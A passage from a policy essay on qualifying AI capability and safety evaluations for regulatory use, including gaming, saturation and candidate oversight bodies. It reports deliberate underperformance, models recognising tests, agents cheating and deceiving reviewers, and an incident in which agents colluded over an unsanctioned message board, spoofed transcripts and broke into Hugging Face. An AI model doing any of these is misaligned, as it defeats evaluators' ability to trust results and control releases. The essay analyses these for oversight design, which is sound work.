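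Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that companies' data on real work show much shorter horizons. He calculates that the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80 percent success rate, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google found in its own. This is a good reason not to use test results to forecast useful work. But a test becomes obsolete when models can solve its tasks, even if they do much worse on real work.

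A test that depends on expert judgment may become obsolete more slowly than one scored by a program, though it costs more to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers that a program checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

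### When a test runs out of hard questions

METR's own task collection shows how quickly a test can become too easy for new models. In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR released an expanded collection in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

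In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described the new collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost all of it. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. METR has since added harder tasks, and public models reach up to 27 hours on them.

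When a test is saturated, its results also depend more on analysts' technical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to one statistical setting that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' results less. If a legal duty depended on the result, a developer near the threshold would have strong reason to dispute such a setting.

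The harm from saturation depends on what the test measures. In the hypothetical biology evaluation, a model passes with a low score, so once every leading model scores high, they all fail. The test no longer helps the regulator choose between them, but it doesn't pass a dangerous one. When a sycophancy test saturates, every model passes, including models that still flatter users in ways the test doesn't cover.

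The biology evaluation could become obsolete in a more dangerous way if its threshold stopped matching the risk. The cyberattack studies described earlier found that agents could soon do nearly all the work that novices had struggled to do with chatbots. If biology agents improved similarly, a model that scored 60 might become dangerous when someone connected it to better laboratory software. The old threshold would still permit its release unless the context of use excluded the new tools.

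### How developers can game a test

Qualifying an evaluation makes gaming it more rewarding. A good score on an ordinary benchmark brings publicity, while a score on a qualified test could determine whether a developer has to add safeguards or delay a release, so a few points might be worth months of sales. Qualification also gives every developer the same test to aim at.

A developer could game the biology test by training its model to do badly on written troubleshooting questions in the test's style. The model would get the low score the developer needed, but it might still help a user who described the same problem differently. For a test where high scores are desirable, the developer would instead train the model on many similar questions.

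Questions can leak by accident. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) estimated that researchers testing OpenAI's models exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to the company, which could have used them in later training. Accidental leaks would tend to raise scores on the biology test and cause false alarms. A dishonest developer could use the same leaked questions to learn what its model had to get wrong.

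A developer can game the test without specially training the model, by running it several times and submitting only the lowest score. A model that typically gets 75 of the 150 biology questions right, like the specialists, has about a 3 percent chance of drawing a set of questions on which it scores 63 or lower and passes. If the developer can run the test ten times, with new questions each time, the chance of passing rises to about 26 percent.

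Developers have had similar opportunities on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that the leaderboard let some developers withhold scores they didn't like. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

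Developers may also game an evaluation without planning to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. The developers divide their budgets each month. They can't see exactly how each benchmark weights different abilities, but they learn which investments raise their scores. When those weights differ from what customers need, a gap opens between scores and customers' satisfaction. The team partly built this gap into the simulation, so the result shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how large the gap is in the real market.

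### When the product recognizes the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The official laboratory test followed a fixed, published pattern of driving. The software monitored steering, speed and other signals, and ran the full pollution controls only when those signals matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

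People at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

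A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so evaluators also have to find out whether recognition changes the result. It is still unclear whether recognition affected Fable 5.2's good results on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior.

For a regulator that permits release after a low score, the main worry is a model that underperforms on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. Such a review would be less informative for a model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down.

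Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR report, says at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. In one case, an agent widened a confidence interval to make its cheated answer look plausible to a reviewer. The summary attributes the cheating to training that rewards results instead of honest effort.

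An incident in July 2026 went much further. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

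According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. They inferred this from a brief review of a very large record, so the motive is less certain than the attack itself. They found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Evaluators who rely on transcripts to catch cheating therefore need separate records that the agents cannot alter.

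A patient's fibrinogen level doesn't change in response to what the FDA will do with the result, although some patients' blood pressure does rise when a doctor measures it. Once FDA reviewers have qualified a biomarker, they can generally assume that its link to an outcome will hold. An AI regulator would have to keep checking whether an evaluation's link to an outcome still held.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to state such assumptions and defend them to outside experts. They think evaluators may be able to show that they have drawn out a model's abilities for misuse, because evaluators can have more access to the model than the public does. They see no clear way to show this for harm that a model causes on its own, since the model might underperform or use a method that no evaluator has thought of. A context of use could state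 these assumptions alongside its other conditions. But Barnett and Thiergart would halt development when a developer could not justify them, which they acknowledge would stop a great deal of work.

### Remedies and what they cost

A regulator could let each qualification lapse after a year unless the requestor showed that the test still worked. Renewal would take little work if it only required checking that the test still distinguished between current models. But if it required another laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year, the next trial would have to start before the last one had finished. The regulator could instead require new trials only when models began to work in a new way, such as when agents replaced chatbots.

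The regulator could qualify the concept of interest and the method for writing, checking and scoring new questions, instead of approving 150 particular questions. This resembles Friends of Cancer Research's proposal to tie a qualification to the biomarker instead of the measuring tool. Each new set of questions would still need calibration. Suppose specialists who have seen neither set average 75 correct answers on the old set and 81 on the new one. The new set is easier by 6 questions, so the threshold should rise from 63 to about 69.

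The specialists are needed because models may have trained on the old questions. If a model scores 90 on the old set and 76 on the new one, which the specialists found easier, the old questions have probably leaked. But human testing becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. AI can't yet reliably design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to try and considered none of the results useful.

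An outside laboratory could keep a large pool of secret questions and draw a new set for each test. This would make it harder to train a model directly on the questions, but it would also prevent scientists outside the laboratory from checking them for mistakes. The laboratory would also have to run the model where its developer can't record the questions, or each test would use up part of the pool. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, moving to private questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

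**Pre-agreed change plans.** Since late 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical devices, including devices with AI, to agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes. The company describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects it expects, and then doesn't need to submit a new application for each one. Friends of Cancer Research modeled its proposal for planned expansions on these agreements. For the biology test, a plan could allow the laboratory to replace a third of the questions every three months as long as the specialists' average stayed between 70 and 80. The first review would take longer because the regulator would have to examine both the plan and the test. A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so it would help more with leaked questions than with a new kind of agent.

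The FDA can rescind a qualification, but it hasn't said in advance what evidence would lead it to. An AI regulator could commit to suspending a test if a model that had passed it later gave novices a large advantage in a laboratory trial, or if evaluators caught a model deliberately underperforming. Suspension would disrupt developers that had planned releases around the test, and the regulator couldn't recall weights that had already been published. If questions leak, the regulator should replace them instead of automatically withdrawing the test, because otherwise a developer that disliked the test could get rid of it by leaking the questions.

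A developer can game one score more easily than several different kinds of evidence. But two written tests may share the same weakness, because a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the other. A better example is the European Union, which added road tests to its laboratory emissions tests in 2017. For AI, evaluators could compare test results with samples of ordinary use, or with a shadow deployment on real assignments. This costs more and raises privacy problems. The regulator also has to decide beforehand what to do when the results conflict, and requiring closer testing would be the safer choice.

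Fresh secret questions, a limit on attempts and a one-year expiry date would probably deal with most ordinary obsolescence and gaming. They would not show that a capable model had performed as well as it could, which is another reason not to release a model on a low score alone.

### Unqualified tests have the same problems

A defender of qualification could reply that tests go out of date and developers game them with or without a regulator's approval. Developers now choose their own tests and usually don't have to announce when one stops working. OpenAI's version of the virology test, for example, did not detect o3's improvement over o1. A qualified test would at least have a public record of its purpose, threshold and known weaknesses, and someone would be responsible for responding to new evidence.

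This reply is right about the alternative, but official approval can also keep a bad test in use. A developer can dismiss criticism of a qualified test by citing the regulator's ruling, and the regulator may be slow to admit that its ruling no longer holds. The FDA's drug center, for example, left its KCCQ ruling unchanged for more than four years. The delay probably did little harm because heart failure had not changed much. If an AI regulator took as long, time horizons would grow more than 8,000-fold in the meantime at the current rate METR reports, and developers could still cite the original ruling.

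## Who would qualify AI evaluations, and where does the comparison fail?

Drug companies care which measures the FDA accepts because they can't sell a drug until the agency approves it. If reviewers doubt a measure, they may reject the drug after years of trials. Using a qualified measure removes one possible objection. If the FDA couldn't refuse approval, its ruling on fibrinogen would have been little more than expert advice.

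AI developers generally don't need permission to release a model in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes the FDA's power to its control of market entry and finds no equivalent for AI. Fines are a weaker substitute, because large technology companies can budget for them.

The FDA also has less influence once a drug is on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

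### What could take the place of approval?

Qualification could still be useful without an approval requirement if some other decision gave developers a reason to want an accepted test. The EU's rule for minor updates already gives them one, because it can let a developer skip outside evaluation of a risk. The developer must be ready to defend its choice of benchmarks to the European Commission, which can fine it. Qualifying a test would settle in advance whether it was an acceptable choice.

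Lawsuits provide a weaker incentive. Connecticut and California have passed laws that let a developer cite an outside assessment in some cases, but this helps only a developer that expects to be sued.

Customers and insurers could also demand qualified tests. AI Now notes that doctors and insurers act as a second check on drugs, since they can decline to recommend or pay for one that the FDA has approved. A bank buying a coding agent might insist on a qualified test of whether the agent falsely reports its progress. The bank would have much less reason to pay for a test of whether strangers could use the same model to make a virus, so customer demand is unlikely to support tests for the worst harms.

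### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests before a product's release and can block the product based on the results. They describe the conditions that make this work for drugs and ask whether AI meets them. The last column shows how their conditions apply to AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Drugs | AI in late 2026 |
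|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | The molecule stays the same after approval | Partly met: developers can specify an exact version, but they update models often and anyone can modify published weights |
| Identifiable companies | A known sponsor submits each drug | Mostly met: a few companies train the leading models, but many others adapt them |
| Measurable risks | Researchers know most side effects to look for and can count them | Poorly met: the worst harms have not happened |
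| Observable testing | Companies register a drug with the FDA before testing it in people | Partly met: outsiders see some tests, but developers run many in private |
| Observable development | A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret | Partly met: large training runs are hard to hide, but smaller ones are not |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and independent scientists examine the evidence | Weakly met: there are few independent evaluators |

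Carpenter and Ezell think measuring risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle. Liver damage from drugs is well defined, and researchers have decades of data on it. For AI, regulators may not even be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming to the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Both methods tend to cover only scenarios somebody has already imagined.

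Outsiders can see more AI testing than they could in 2024. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. But there are already disputes over what those evaluators may publish.

AI development may be getting harder to observe. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that regulators could detect new models by the large amount of computing power used to train them, but many of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less computing power than California's legal threshold. Harm can also occur before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only a model's release would have applied too late.

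AI Now adds that the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than general-purpose models. Evaluators can check whether software reads scans accurately, but they can't identify in advance everything that could go wrong with a model that people use for almost anything. AI Now also wants regulators to measure benefits, as the FDA does when it asks whether a drug works. A regulator would need evidence of benefits to set the threshold for a safety test, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what users lose when a safe model is restricted.

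### Two replies

Qualifying a test requires much less than approving a model. A regulator approving a model would have to consider every serious risk it might pose, but to qualify a test it only has to decide what one score shows about one risk, for an exact version of the test used in a stated way. This answers much of the objection about general-purpose models, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring risk when a low score would permit release.

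The other reply is that some of the conditions in the table, such as the registration of drugs before human trials, are results of regulation. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect most medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Pharmacology, statistics and trial methods improved over the same period, partly because regulators needed them. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown FDA-style approval of AI to be impossible.

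This history is a good reason to give an AI regulator modest powers before its tests are perfect. It is a weaker argument for starting with qualification alone, because when the FDA began qualifying biomarkers in 2007, it had already had the authority to keep drugs off the market for about 70 years. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that learning gradually is dangerous if an early mistake could be catastrophic.

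### The US center

The obvious American candidate is the recently renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It develops AI tests and manages voluntary agreements with developers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out its responsibilities. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would give it a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

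CAISI has good formal access to AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center has new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it tests models before release.

The US center for AI safety has much weaker resources and independence than the FDA. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the center receives $10 million a year and has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally.

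The center has also stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials ordered a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The order put three other agencies in charge of a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Classified testing may help the government spot threats, but it can't serve the same purpose as FDA qualification, which depends on rival companies and outside scientists being able to read the regulator's reasons.

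The center has nevertheless produced the closest American parallel to a qualification project. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed the questions with experts and kept them unpublished. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The benchmark appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025.

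DualChem resembles a tool submitted by a requestor, but it lacks a context of use. Scale says the government has to make the policy decisions, and neither partner has announced what should happen when a model scores 67 percent. Scale also presents the benchmark as a way to study how much a model could help a novice, but the biology trials suggest that questions alone can't measure that.

### The UK AI Security Institute

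The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches their risks. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It has published some of the evidence a qualification would need, including its study of novices writing protocols for recreating a virus.

The institute does not license models and relies on developers' cooperation for early access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The two weeks of elicitation in the illustrative biology statement would not have fit in that time.

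Public funding makes the institute financially independent of developers, but a developer unhappy with a ruling could give it less access next time. The institute is therefore better placed to produce evidence than to qualify tests, at least until British law makes a regulatory decision depend on the results.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers are a few months old, so the office has little record of using them.

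Access for outside evaluators is less certain. The code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **Basic:** evaluators submit questions and read the answers. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **Intermediate:** evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial technical information. This would suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
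- **Full:** evaluators can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further. This would suit cases in which the release depends on the result.

A context of use could specify one of these levels, so that a developer could not claim a qualified result after giving evaluators too little access to find a hidden ability.

The office does not depend on developers for its budget, but it belongs to a political institution that wants Europe to attract AI investment. It would therefore need to publish its scientific reasons separately from any policy decision. It is still the best candidate of the three public bodies because it can make decisions that developers have to take seriously.

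### Private verification organizations

Connecticut and California plan to recognize private organizations that assess AI. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, quotes the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield as saying that the government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether companies meet them.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) gives the private organizations a larger role. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, the metrics it will use and the target levels. The state's consumer protection department will run the pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, but only "within available appropriations", so the Act does not guarantee dedicated staff.

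This arrangement has some features of qualification. The state approves each verifier for a specific scope, and the verifier must reassess a model after a major change. The state can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were at fault. But the state approves an organization and its program, not a test that anyone may use. Two organizations could set different targets for the same risk, and developers could choose the organization with the easier target.

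Developers would gain little from taking part. They could use the verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the approved scope. They couldn't use it in a case brought by the state attorney general, and they would lose the benefit if they acted recklessly or misled the verifier.

California's law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for verifiers by January 2028. Applicants will have to list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A verifier could still assess a client leniently to win repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues compare this danger to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to whichever agency would give the best rating.

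Neither law forces developers to give these organizations access to their models. Qualified staff are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of evaluators is small and has close social and professional ties to the leading AI companies.

Private organizations would be more useful for running tests that a public body had already qualified. Developers could choose among them on price and speed, but would face the same test and threshold whichever they hired. Kalkar and colleagues likewise argue that a verifier can't credibly certify its own methods, and recommend that separate research institutions run validation studies.

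### Who would prepare the evidence?

Outside requestors, often public-private partnerships, normally develop the tools that the FDA reviews. An AI partnership would need developers as members because they hold most of the necessary materials, such as older versions of models, variants that don't refuse requests, and records of how people use the models. But developers also know that a sensitive test could delay their own releases.

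The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a possible model for managing this conflict. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, while separate research and review committees work independently of the sponsors. In an AI version, developers would supply models and money, and an outside laboratory would write the questions and run the tests. Independent statisticians would publish their analysis plan before seeing any scores, so that nobody could change the definition of success afterward.

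Outside test builders can also have conflicts of interest. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. The stake doesn't show that DualChem is biased, but a regulator should require requestors to disclose such interests and have someone else check the results.

Developers should not control the budget either. AI Now warns that the FDA's reliance on industry fees gives companies leverage over the agency, because the agency has to account to them for its spending. Kalkar and colleagues propose mandatory fees paid into a common fund, with an administrator who chooses and pays the evaluators. Making every developer contribute would require a law. Without one, a company could withdraw its money or its models when early results looked unfavorable.

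### The least a pilot would need

The EU AI Office could run a pilot without waiting for new legislation. It would need five things.

At first, the office would decide only whether an updated model can skip outside evaluation for cyberattack risk. Cyberattack tasks are a good place to start because a program can score them, so evaluators can run the large number of tasks needed to detect a small increase in ability.

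The office would qualify the test for only one use, which is comparing a minor update with a fully assessed earlier model when both are available only through the developer's own online service. It would exclude models with published weights, updates that add major new tools, and comparisons with a model that no outside evaluator had examined.

A few specialist reviewers would work only on the pilot, so that urgent enforcement cases didn't take up their time. The office would pay for the validation runs from its own budget or a research grant, since it could not compel developers to pay.

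The office would have to decide within six months of receiving the evidence, including time spent checking that the submission was complete. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time, so the evidence would have to cover models released shortly before the decision.

The office would publish the context of use, the results and its reasoning, even if it refused to qualify the test, but it could keep the tasks secret. If it qualified the test, it would also commit to accept its results within that context of use without asking each developer to defend the test again.

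During the first year, outside evaluators would still examine a random sample of the updates that the test had cleared. If they checked 20 and found no increase in danger in any of them, the share of wrongly cleared updates could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That error rate might be acceptable for minor updates to a model already assessed in detail, but it would be far too high for deciding whether to release a new model.

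The office should also record how many developers chose the test over their own benchmarks, and whether its staff kept the promise not to reopen the argument over the test. If few developers used it, the office could ask the rest for their reasons before qualifying a second test.
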